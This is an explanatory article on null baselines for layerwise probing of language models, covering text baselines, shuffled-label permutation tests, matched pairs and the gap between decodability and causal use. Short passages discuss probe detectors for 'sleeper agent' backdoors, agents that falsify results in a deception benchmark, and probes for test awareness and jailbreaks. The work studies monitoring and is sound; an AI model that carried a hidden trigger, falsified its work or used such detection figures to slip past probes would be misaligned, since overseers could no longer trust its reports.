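# Null baselines for claims that concepts emerge across a language model's layers

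## What a layerwise probe measures and what its curve can show

A language model converts text into vectors of numbers and revises those vectors through a stack of layers before it predicts the next word. Researchers use probing to find out what information the intermediate vectors carry. They run a few hundred or a few thousand labeled texts (true or false, toxic or harmless) through the model, save the vectors, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each text's label from the vectors alone. Training a probe at every layer gives one score per layer, and plotting the scores against depth gives a depth curve. When the curve starts low and then climbs, researchers often write that the concept "emerges" at the layer where it climbs.

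Curves of that shape are easy to get, sometimes from labels that a word count could predict. A score therefore needs a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One such comparison is a null baseline, which is the score that the same analysis gives in a case the researcher has constructed to lack the claimed property.

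### Layers, the residual stream and labels

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then does two things. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there, and the running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

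$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream just after layer $k$'s attention adds its output. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The stream's values on a particular text are its activations. At each token position they form a vector, which has 5,120 entries in LLaMA-2-13B.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information in the input tends to persist. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says that "information persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it." A probe at layer 20 may therefore be detecting a word that was already present at layer 0.

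The curve also depends on which token the probe reads. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and read the residual stream at the full stop. At layer 0 that vector is identical for every statement, because the embedding of a full stop does not depend on the words before it, so the curve has to start at chance. It will then rise as soon as attention brings over information from any word that correlates with the label, whether or not the model computes anything about truth.

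A probe can score well by using any feature that predicts the researcher's labels. In the city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe that scores well on them might be detecting probability rather than truth. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation is −0.63. Marks and Tegmark used this reversal, along with a separate dataset of likely and unlikely non-factual text, to distinguish truth from probability.

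### Fitting a probe at each layer

For a yes/no label, the usual linear probe is logistic regression:

$$\hat p_\ell(x) = \sigma(w_\ell^\top h_\ell(x) + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The researcher freezes the model, splits the texts into a training part and a held-out part, finds the weights $w_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ that best predict the training labels, and scores the resulting classifier on the held-out part. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure at the next layer, so neighbouring points on a depth curve come from different classifiers.

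Training scores are uninformative here. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, and in 5,120 dimensions a flat boundary can separate that many points under almost any labelling, including a random one. Choosing the best layer by its held-out score causes a milder form of the same problem. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which probes for unsafe behaviour in AI agents, avoids this by choosing the layer on validation folds inside the training pool and scoring the test split once.

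The difference-of-means direction needs no optimisation. It is the vector from one class's average activation to the other's:

$$\theta_\ell = \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}$$

The score of a new text is the dot product $\theta_\ell^\top h_\ell(x)$. Marks and Tegmark prefer this direction to the one logistic regression finds, because a second feature in the data can distort the latter. If that feature varies along a direction that is not orthogonal to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference, which helps classification but moves the weights away from the truth direction. In their experiments, the difference of means classified about as well as logistic regression and had more effect on the model's answers when they intervened with it.

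### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of the $n$ held-out texts that the probe labels correctly:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

A probe's accuracy depends on its threshold, the score above which it outputs "yes", and on the class balance. If 90% of texts are negative, a probe that always outputs "no" has an accuracy of 0.9.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives with scores $s$:

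$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac12\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy at a threshold of 2.5 is also 0.75. Adding ten to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but lowers accuracy to 0.5, because every score is then above the threshold.

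*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies fixed probes at successive steps of a puzzle-solving model's output. The share of exactly correct readings falls as the output proceeds, but AUROC in the middle layers stays at 1.0. The fall comes from a threshold that no longer fits, since the representation still separates the classes perfectly.

AUROC can also overstate how well a probe works when few false alarms are acceptable. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, a probe for falsification reaches an AUROC of 0.979. But it catches 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold is set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it is set to flag 1%.

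### From image classifiers to truth and deception

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without changing it. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers it studied, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

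They also explained why such a curve is odd. Processing cannot add information about the label: if $Z$ is computed from $Y$ and $Y$ from $X$, then $Z$ carries at most as much information about $X$ as $Y$ does. What rises with depth is how easily a linear classifier can get at the information. (A language-model probe that reads one token position can gain information with depth, but only because attention fetches it from elsewhere in the same text.)

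Three years later, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed the layers of Google's language model BERT and found that, on average, parts of speech came first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Individual sentences often departed from this order.

Their paper also gave an early warning about inferring locations from curves. For many tasks, letting the probe see one more layer helped most in layers 1 to 7 of 24. But when a probe had access to all layers and learned how much weight to put on each, the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shallow statistics that are enough to solve the easy cases.

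Safety researchers have since applied the method to concepts with higher stakes. Marks and Tegmark worked on truth partly because earlier truth probes had failed on sentences containing "not". Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced toxicity and truthfulness through the layers of two small models. Researchers who probe for deception lack the agreed labels that linguists had for parts of speech, and they don't have as good an idea of what the results should look like, so they rely more on baselines.

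### Four claims that rest on one curve

Suppose a depth curve for truth stays near 0.5 for several layers, rises steeply, and levels off at 0.95. An author might use it to support any of four claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Null baseline that bears on it | Result that would undercut the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The concept can be decoded at layer $\ell$ | Shuffled-label null (refit after permuting the labels); control task (fixed random labels for each word type); random-direction null, if the claim concerns one particular direction | The null scores come close to the real one |
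| 2. It can be decoded better at layer $\ell$ than from the input | Text baseline (words, length, format or input embeddings) | The text predicts the label equally well |
| 3. Training produced that gain | Untrained-model null (same architecture, some or all weights randomised) | The gain also appears with random weights |
| 4. The gain arrives abruptly at a given depth | A gradual rise with the same amount of noise | The gradual rise fits the scores equally well |

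Decodability is easy to achieve. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input in full. Linear probes are less prone to this, but not immune.

A gain over the input is a more interesting result, but the input is often a strong baseline. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before BERT had used any context. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of emotions, reports that probes with high accuracy in some early layers did poorly on later layers, and suggests that they had picked up cues such as sentence length. No layer adds information about the label, so a layer can improve on the input only for a certain kind of classifier. A weak text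 baseline exaggerates the gain, and a second language model reading the raw text might erase it.

Even a real gain over the input may not come from training. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers.

The word "emerges" most strongly suggests an abrupt change, which is hard to judge by eye. Palit and colleagues define a concept's "belief point" as the layer with the largest single-step rise in the average probe score of positive examples. Every rising curve has such a layer, even a noisy straight line. The score is also a raw dot product, so it grows even if the activation vectors only get longer. For truthfulness, the belief point is layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B but layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B, which fits badly with the idea that a representation of truth forms in the middle of a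 network.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* has better evidence for its "sharp phase transition at layer 4". Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 fail on all later layers, while probes trained on layers 4 to 7 work on all four of those layers. The arrangement of the activations therefore changes abruptly. This alone does not show that the information was absent earlier, because a probe also fails to transfer when the same information is encoded in a different direction.

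### Three things called emergence

In a depth curve, "emergence" means change across the layers of one trained model as it processes one text. The word is also used for change during training and for differences between small and large models. Marks and Tegmark use it for both layers and model size. They write that truth representations "emerge with scale" and that the visible separation of true from false statements "emerges rapidly in early-middle layers".

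Evidence about emergence during training is not evidence about emergence across layers. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads, attention components that continue a repeated sequence, which form suddenly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) follows probes through a single training run and finds that features that depend on one word arrived abruptly, while features that depend on several words together arrived gradually.

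In all three, however, an all-or-nothing measure such as exact-match accuracy can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains many reported emergent abilities of large models. Barez and colleagues accept the explanation for some cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures. *The Ignition Index* (2026) studies transitions within a forward pass and scores its probes on a continuous scale to avoid jumps caused by the measure.

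### Decoding is not use

None of the four claims shows that the model uses the concept, even if the results beat every null baseline. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the probing procedure, which trains the probe separately from the model and makes no further use of the model's original task once the researcher has saved the activations. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

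*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tests whether decodable information is used in two-layer models trained to close nested brackets, a task whose correct algorithm is known. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but erasing the direction for nesting depth from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Further interventions suggested that the depth information helps compute where attention goes, so calling it "decodable but unused" would overstate the result.

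The same gap appears in larger models and for truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, next to the layer where earlier work had found peak accuracy. They split the activations into thousands of learned features. Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, 2 were also among the 16 that most affected the model's true/false answer. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Palit and colleagues found a clearer separation for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features specific to the probe cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but changed none of the model's next tokens.

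In image models that count objects, the peak of a probe's depth curve can fail to show where the model counts. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that vectors for the object regions influence the predicted count in the middle layers, even though probes read the count from them only weakly there. In the final layers, probes read the count well, but changing those vectors has no effect on the prediction.

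A probe can reliably detect a behaviour without finding a direction that the model itself uses. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 detector by MacDiarmid and colleagues for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector uses a difference-of-means direction computed from generic question-and-answer pairs, and it identifies triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this score to triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. On that explanation, the score shows that the detector works well, but it is weak evidence that this particular direction means anything.

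## Checking what the input text alone gives away

The easiest null baseline to run uses no activations. The researcher trains a simple classifier on the text of the examples, with the same labels and splits as the probe, and compares its score with the probe's. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model's layers added anything.

### Words, length, template and embeddings

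The usual text classifier is logistic regression on TF-IDF features (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Each text becomes a list with one number per vocabulary word. If $\text{df}(w)$ of the $N$ training texts contain the word $w$, its number in text $d$ is

$$\text{tfidf}(w,d) = \text{count}(w,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

A word that occurs in every text gets zero, and one that occurs in 10 texts out of 1,000 gets about 4.6 per occurrence. Software packages vary the formula slightly. The list discards word order unless the researcher also counts pairs of adjacent words.

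A prompt's length can predict its label as well as its vocabulary can. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared reasoning prompts with factual-recall prompts in the small model Qwen3-0.6B, at first using mathematics problems from one dataset and factual questions from another. Token count alone separated the two types of prompt with an AUROC of 0.994. Templates can also give away the label when positive and negative examples come from different sources. Researchers can check for this by coding each template or source as a category and predicting the label from the category alone.

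Some cues are specific to the dataset. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used a probe to detect whether a question was about events after a model's training data ended. The probe reached 98.2%, but nearly all the questions about later events named a year, and text features alone reached 94 to 95%.

The remaining text baseline is a probe on layer 0, the input embeddings. It should use the average of the embeddings over the whole text, since a probe that is limited to a final full stop can only perform at chance at this layer.

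In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), probes on 22 models used the activations at a medical claim's last token to predict how strong the evidence for the claim was. Scores rose from the embedding layer through roughly the lower third of the network and then levelled off, at a median peak AUROC of 0.718. TF-IDF, which uses only weighted word counts, scored 0.789 on the same claims. The rising curve therefore means little as evidence that the concept emerged across layers, since a simple text baseline predicted evidence strength better.

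### Sentiment with and without negation

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentence templates. Each probe's input was the average of the activations over a prompt. The 144 training prompts and 48 held-out prompts shared no adjectives. Accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and through most of the model's 26 layers, dipping to about 0.96 to 0.98 near the end.

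Holding out vocabulary stops a probe from memorising words, but the probe can still generalise to unseen words because embeddings place words with similar uses close together. If the probe's weights give "wonderful" a high score, they will probably give "glorious" a high score too, even if "glorious" never appeared in training. A TF-IDF classifier has no weight for an unseen word, so it will score near chance on such a split and make the probe look better than it should. The layer-0 check is therefore even more important when vocabulary is held out.

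Leung also refitted the probe on shuffled labels and subtracted its accuracy from the real one. This difference, a looser version of selectivity, peaked at 0.73. That is strong evidence that the probe had not merely fitted noise, but it is no evidence that the layers built anything, since the embeddings already separated the classes perfectly. (The figure is also oddly high. With two balanced classes the shuffled probe should average 0.5, and 0.73 implies that it scored about 0.27. An unlucky shuffle on 48 prompts might explain it.)

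Leung then chose a label that no single word determines, which is whether the phrase is positive after accounting for negation. This label is an exclusive-or, because it is positive when the phrase has either a positive adjective or the word "not", but not both. The last column below gives the score that a linear function of the words would assign, with one weight per word and an offset $b$.

| Phrase | Positive adjective | Contains "not" | Label | Linear score |
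|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1 | 0 | positive | $b + w_{\text{wonderful}}$ |
| not wonderful | 1 | 1 | negative | $b + w_{\text{wonderful}} + w_{\text{not}}$ |
| terrible | 0 | 0 | negative | $b + w_{\text{terrible}}$ |
| not terrible | 0 | 1 | positive | $b + w_{\text{terrible}} + w_{\text{not}}$ |

To classify all four correctly, the function must score both positive phrases above zero and both negative phrases below zero. The two positive scores would then have a sum above zero, and the two negative scores a sum below zero. This is impossible because both sums equal $2b + w_{\text{wonderful}} + w_{\text{terrible}} + w_{\text{not}}$. Averaged embeddings fail for the same reason, because the positive phrases together contain the same words as the negative ones.

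A linear function can still get three of the four right, so an accuracy of up to 0.75 doesn't require the model to have combined the words. Logistic regression on balanced data gets only 0.5, because every word occurs equally often with both labels and the best weight for each word is therefore zero.

Leung's probe scored 0.500 at layer 0 on 64 held-out prompts. It scored 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98 at layers 1 to 7, and 1.000 at layer 8. Layer 5 was the first to score above 0.75. With 64 prompts, the standard error near chance is about 0.06, so the variation across layers 1 to 3 may be noise.

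This is good evidence that the middle layers make something linearly readable that was not linearly readable in the input. It doesn't show that the model computes negation at layer 8, a question Leung leaves to experiments that intervene on the activations. Nor does it show that training was necessary, because random nonlinear layers can also make an exclusive-or separable. Randomising the blocks while keeping the embeddings would test whether it was. The design also needs something that flips the label cleanly, as negation does for sentiment and truth. It's harder to think of an equivalent for harm.

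### Probe scores beside text scores

Researchers have run text baselines on less artificial concepts, with results ranging from a large gain to a clear loss. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for ten emotions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probed for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks questions by how demanding they are. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

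| Concept | Measure | Text baseline | Probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of clinical evidence (Tayebi Arasteh) | AUROC | 0.789 | 0.718 | −7.1 |
| Harmful or harmless prompt (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy | 84–100%, mostly above 95% | above 98% | Small in most cases |
| Reasoning or factual recall (Nabi) | AUROC | 0.991 | 1.000 | +0.9 |
| Ten emotions (*From Encoding to Generation*) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 63.6% | +9.0 |
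| Bloom's taxonomy (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*) | Accuracy | 73% | 90% | +17 |

The emotion probe's gain depends heavily on the baseline. The probe beat one with shuffled labels, which scored 10.6%, by 53 points. It beat TF-IDF and a probe on the embeddings (54.5%) by only 9 points.

For reasoning and recall, there is hardly any gain to explain. Nabi argues that the activations contain more separating information than the words, but the gap of 0.009 between the two scores is smaller than the TF-IDF score's spread across folds (0.011). The difference-of-means direction already scored about 0.992 at layer 1.

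Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed five models for factors that people weigh when they blame someone, such as intention and foreknowledge. In the three larger models, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) approached 90% for intention and obligation, and the probes beat a TF-IDF baseline on the scenario text across most layers. Yu, Kong and colleagues don't claim the same for the two smallest models. For the constructed scenarios, each test fold contained a type of scenario absent from training, which probably removes many of the words TF-IDF relies on. An embedding probe would have been a stronger baseline.

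The same caution applies to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), where a word-statistics classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on other datasets.

An average over concepts can also hide some that the text alone predicts well. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed three models for steps in their written reasoning, and the probes beat the text baselines overall in each model. The main exception was decomposition, or breaking a problem into parts. The text classifier did slightly better there because the models use stock phrases for this step. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports TF-IDF AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safety training). For sentiment, TF-IDF scored 0.83 and a probe transferred from another model scored 0.97. The paper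 attributes the difference to features such as negation and sarcasm.

Labels that describe the model's own behaviour are somewhat different, since the prompt's wording may not reveal what a particular model will do. Kazei probed three small models, just before they began to answer, for whether they would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. The probes beat the best text baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, though the Llama gain is within noise. When Kazei passed the Qwen probe's direction through the model's output layer, the top ten tokens were all versions of "as", and Qwen's refusals almost always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". So the Qwen probe found something in the activations that the text baselines missed, but it may be the next word rather than a representation of not knowing.

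### The gain at each layer

A defender of a probing result can fairly reply that a concept may be present in the text and still be refined by the model. Harm, for instance, is partly a matter of vocabulary. A strong text baseline doesn't rule out further processing, but it does change the quantity worth reporting, which becomes the gain at each layer:

$$G_\ell = S_\ell - \max_t S^{\text{text}}_t$$

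Here $S_\ell$ is the probe's held-out score at layer $\ell$, and $S^{\text{text}}_t$ is the score of text baseline $t$. The gain is measured against the baselines tried, so a stronger text classifier could shrink it.

Taking the best layer inflates the probe's gain over the input text. Kazei notes that the probe's score is the best of 29 correlated attempts and the text baseline's is the best of four, so margins of a couple of points can appear with no signal. On Kazei's benchmark, the Qwen probe for whether an answer would be correct gained 3 points at most.

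A badly fitted text baseline also inflates a probe's gain over that baseline. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training. In simulations with no such signal, a test based on the largest gain gave false positives 3% of the time when the text baseline had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. Adding features without adding examples made the text classifier fit worse, lowering its accuracy from 0.652 to 0.570. An embedding probe largely avoids this problem because it has as many features as the probes at later layers.

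Subtracting one text score from every layer lowers the curve but doesn't change its shape, which can also be misleading. Braun took texts from a single class, split them by a surface property, and trained probes to tell the halves apart in two small Pythia models. The depth curves peaked in the middle of the network and then fell, spanning 12.6 points in one model and 29.1 in the other. When the two sets being compared were already well matched, the same procedure gave spans of only 3 to 4 points. A rise after layer 0 can therefore come from the model re-encoding surface features. Consistent with this, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that words may still influence the activations at depths where a linear probe can no longer identify them easily.

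Braun proposes subtracting this surface-only curve at each layer. On real models, the correction varied more between random splits than the test statistic did under shuffled labels. Once Braun accounted for this variation, the p-value of the one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's can also hide information that only the activations provide. If both score 80% but make different mistakes, the gain is zero, even though the activations clearly contain something the text classifier missed. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) address this by measuring how much the activations improve prediction when the probe also has the baseline's features. When they conditioned on word embeddings, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

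Tayebi Arasteh ran a test of this kind by adding the TF-IDF classifier's score to the activations. The combined classifier did 5.6 points worse than TF-IDF alone and did not improve on it for any of the 22 models. An ideal classifier could have tied by ignoring the activations, so the loss reflects the difficulty of fitting thousands of extra features, and the test could have missed a small contribution from the activations. The probe's score still had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the true grade after controlling for the TF-IDF score, which hints at such a contribution. The paper reports that this correlation was not significant in any model, which is surprising for a test set of 3,093 claims.

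### Matched pairs

Researchers can also build the examples so that the text baseline fails. They write two versions of each example, changing as little as possible to flip the label, and keep both on the same side of the train-test split.

Wang and colleagues used pairs of prompts to test probes they had trained on ordinary datasets. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts with harmless content but the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had classified at least 98.6% of the originals as harmful, but they correctly classified only 8 to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

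These probes had evidently learned the form of a harmful request, which was enough to fit the labels because the harmless training examples came from general instruction datasets. The activations may still contain a better signal. A probe trained on both members of each pair couldn't rely on form and might find that signal.

Even carefully matched pairs differ. "Bomb" and "bread" are different words, so a probe could learn a list of dangerous nouns and extend it to unseen ones through their embeddings. To prevent this, each suspicious word should appear in both classes, as adjectives do in the exclusive-or design. For example, "How to kill a Python process" is harmless but contains "kill". Wang and colleagues found false-positive rates of 40 to 80% on a set of such prompts. The bomb and bread prompts also differ in fluency, since "make a bread" is not idiomatic English. If a language model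 rewrites only one side of the pairs, its style becomes a cue, so it should rewrite both.

Matching discards data, and groups matched on one property can still differ on another. When Nabi paired prompts strictly by length, only 20 examples remained. Matching the two groups' length distributions in bins of ten tokens kept 400 examples and reduced the AUROC of length to 0.66, but TF-IDF scored 0.991 on this dataset. Tayebi Arasteh looked for nearly identical claims with different evidence grades and found almost none. The researcher should therefore rerun every text baseline on the matched set and check that each scores near chance.

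A test set can go further and use wording that suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for what capabilities a request calls for, such as what kind of source it needs, and tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 points, depending on the type of capability. For probes said to detect when a model is being tested, the equivalent is to put ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark.

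## Shuffling the labels

Unlike a text baseline, which removes the activations, the shuffled-label null keeps them and breaks their link to the labels, so the refitted probe has no real relationship to learn. Repeating this many times shows how high the same analysis can score through luck or a mistake in the setup. Statisticians call this a permutation test. Golland and Fischl (2003) used it for classifiers trained on small sets of medical scans, and *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studied it as a check on whether a classifier has found real class structure.

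### Running the test

For one layer, the procedure is:

1. Divide the examples into folds, and keep the same folds throughout.
2. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the held-out score, $S_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Permute the labels. The number of examples in each class stays the same.
4. Redo every step that uses labels, including feature selection, the choice of penalty and the fit itself.
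5. Score the refitted probe against the shuffled labels of the held-out examples.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 $B$ times, which gives the null scores $S_1, \dots, S_B$.

The language model doesn't need to run again, because its activations haven't changed. But refitting with 100 shuffles, 32 layers and five folds takes 16,000 fits, not counting any search over penalties.

It is easy to do only part of step 4. Suppose a researcher uses all the labels to pick the 50 most predictive of 5,120 activation entries, and only then splits the data. The selection has already used the held-out labels, so even random labels will give a score above chance. The null reveals this mistake only if the researcher repeats the selection after each shuffle. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea*, a brain-imaging study, repeated its selection at ten settings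 in each of 10,000 shuffles and kept the highest of the ten accuracies, so the null included the same choice among settings as the real analysis. Picking the best of many layers requires a similar adjustment.

The Monte Carlo p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the observed one, counting the observed score itself:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in interpretability, notes that this is about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. With a single shuffle it is 0.5, so one shuffled run gives a rough idea of chance but is not a significance test.

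The added 1 is for the real labelling, which is also one of the possible orderings. If the labels carry no information, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so it lands in the top $k$ with probability $k/(B+1)$.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out what happens without the 1. A test at threshold $\alpha$ then gives a false positive with probability

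$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the false positive rate is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.9% with 100. The error matters more when there are many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and these stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing. Similarly, someone testing 50 concepts at 32 layers with 100 shuffles should expect about 16 p-values of zero from noise.

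### Nulls that are shifted or wide

If the probe outputs "yes" for a share $q$ of the held-out texts, and a share $\pi$ of them are positive, its expected accuracy on shuffled labels is

$$q\pi + (1-q)(1-\pi)$$

This makes the effect of class imbalance easy to see. With $q = 0$ and $\pi = 0.1$, the null accuracy is 0.9, so an observed accuracy of 0.91 is only 0.01 above it. The null AUROC remains 0.5 under the same imbalance.

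A small sample widens the null distribution without moving its center. With 48 held-out texts and balanced classes, the standard deviation of accuracy under the null is about 0.07, so a score of 0.6 is unremarkable. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tests probes on neural networks trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One probe separated Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia in 59 people with an AUROC of 0.670. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and the resulting p-value was 0.099, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

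Repeated items are a more serious problem, and the test catches them only if the researcher gives every copy of an item the same shuffled label. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) examines classifiers that diagnose Parkinson's disease from phone recordings. The smallest voice dataset had 22 people with at least 100 recordings each. The researchers split the recordings at random, as many earlier studies had done, so each person's voice appeared in both the training and test data. They then shuffled the diagnoses between people, so that all of a person's recordings kept a single label.

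These shuffled labels have nothing to do with disease, but the null was centered at an AUROC of 0.95. The classifier could recognize a voice and assign it the label paired with that voice in training. The score with real diagnoses fell in the middle of the null, so there was little evidence that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's. For a finger-tapping task with the same number of people, the score with real diagnoses fell in the tail of the null, which suggests that the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as the people.

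Shuffling the recordings individually would have hidden the leak. Two recordings of the same person would usually have received unrelated labels, so recognizing the voice would not have helped predict the label, and the null score would have been near 0.5. The real score would then have looked like excellent evidence of a disease signal. A dataset with ten paraphrases of each statement carries the same risk if the researcher splits and shuffles the sentences individually.

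Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, show how much a clean split can change a result. They recorded 1,600 grasping movements from 20 children with autism and 20 without.

| Split | Accuracy with real labels | Null from shuffling by child | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements divided at random | 1.00 | Entirely above 0.5 | 0.170 |
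| Each child on one side only | 0.75 | Around 0.5 | 0.010 |

The perfect score is not significant because about one shuffle in six matched it. Only the lower score supports a difference between the groups. Leakage also harmed the choice of settings. When Cavallo and colleagues tuned the classifier on leaky folds and then tested it on unseen children, accuracy was 0.58, not significantly above chance.

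### The unit of shuffling

The ranking argument behind the p-value assumes that the labels are exchangeable: if they carried no information, every ordering in the shuffling scheme would be as likely as the real one. How the data were produced determines which orderings meet this condition.

| Structure of the data | What to shuffle | What the shuffle preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examples | Single labels | Class balance |
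| Several examples per text or person, all with one label | Whole texts or people | Which examples share a label |
| Several examples per text or person, with different labels | Labels within each text or person | Each text's or person's share of positives |
| Label frequency varies with token position | Labels within each position | Each position's share of positives |

Some restricted schemes are invalid. "Balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each class into the other, give too many false positives, even though they seem to remove the real signal completely. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) explain why in *Exact testing with random permutations*. The proof that the test works requires the permitted shuffles to form a group, so that doing one permitted shuffle after another always gives another permitted shuffle. Shuffling within people and shuffling whole people both meet this requirement.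 Balanced shuffles do not, because two in a row can restore the original labels, and leaving the labels unchanged is not a balanced shuffle.

In Zare's seizure task, every patient contributed four-second segments recorded both during and outside seizures, so Zare shuffled the labels among each patient's own segments. In the Alzheimer's task, each person had one diagnosis, so Zare shuffled the diagnoses among people and gave all of a person's segments the new diagnosis.

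| Task | People | Segments | Real AUROC | Null mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | 23 | 9,712 | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 65 | 13,170 | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 |

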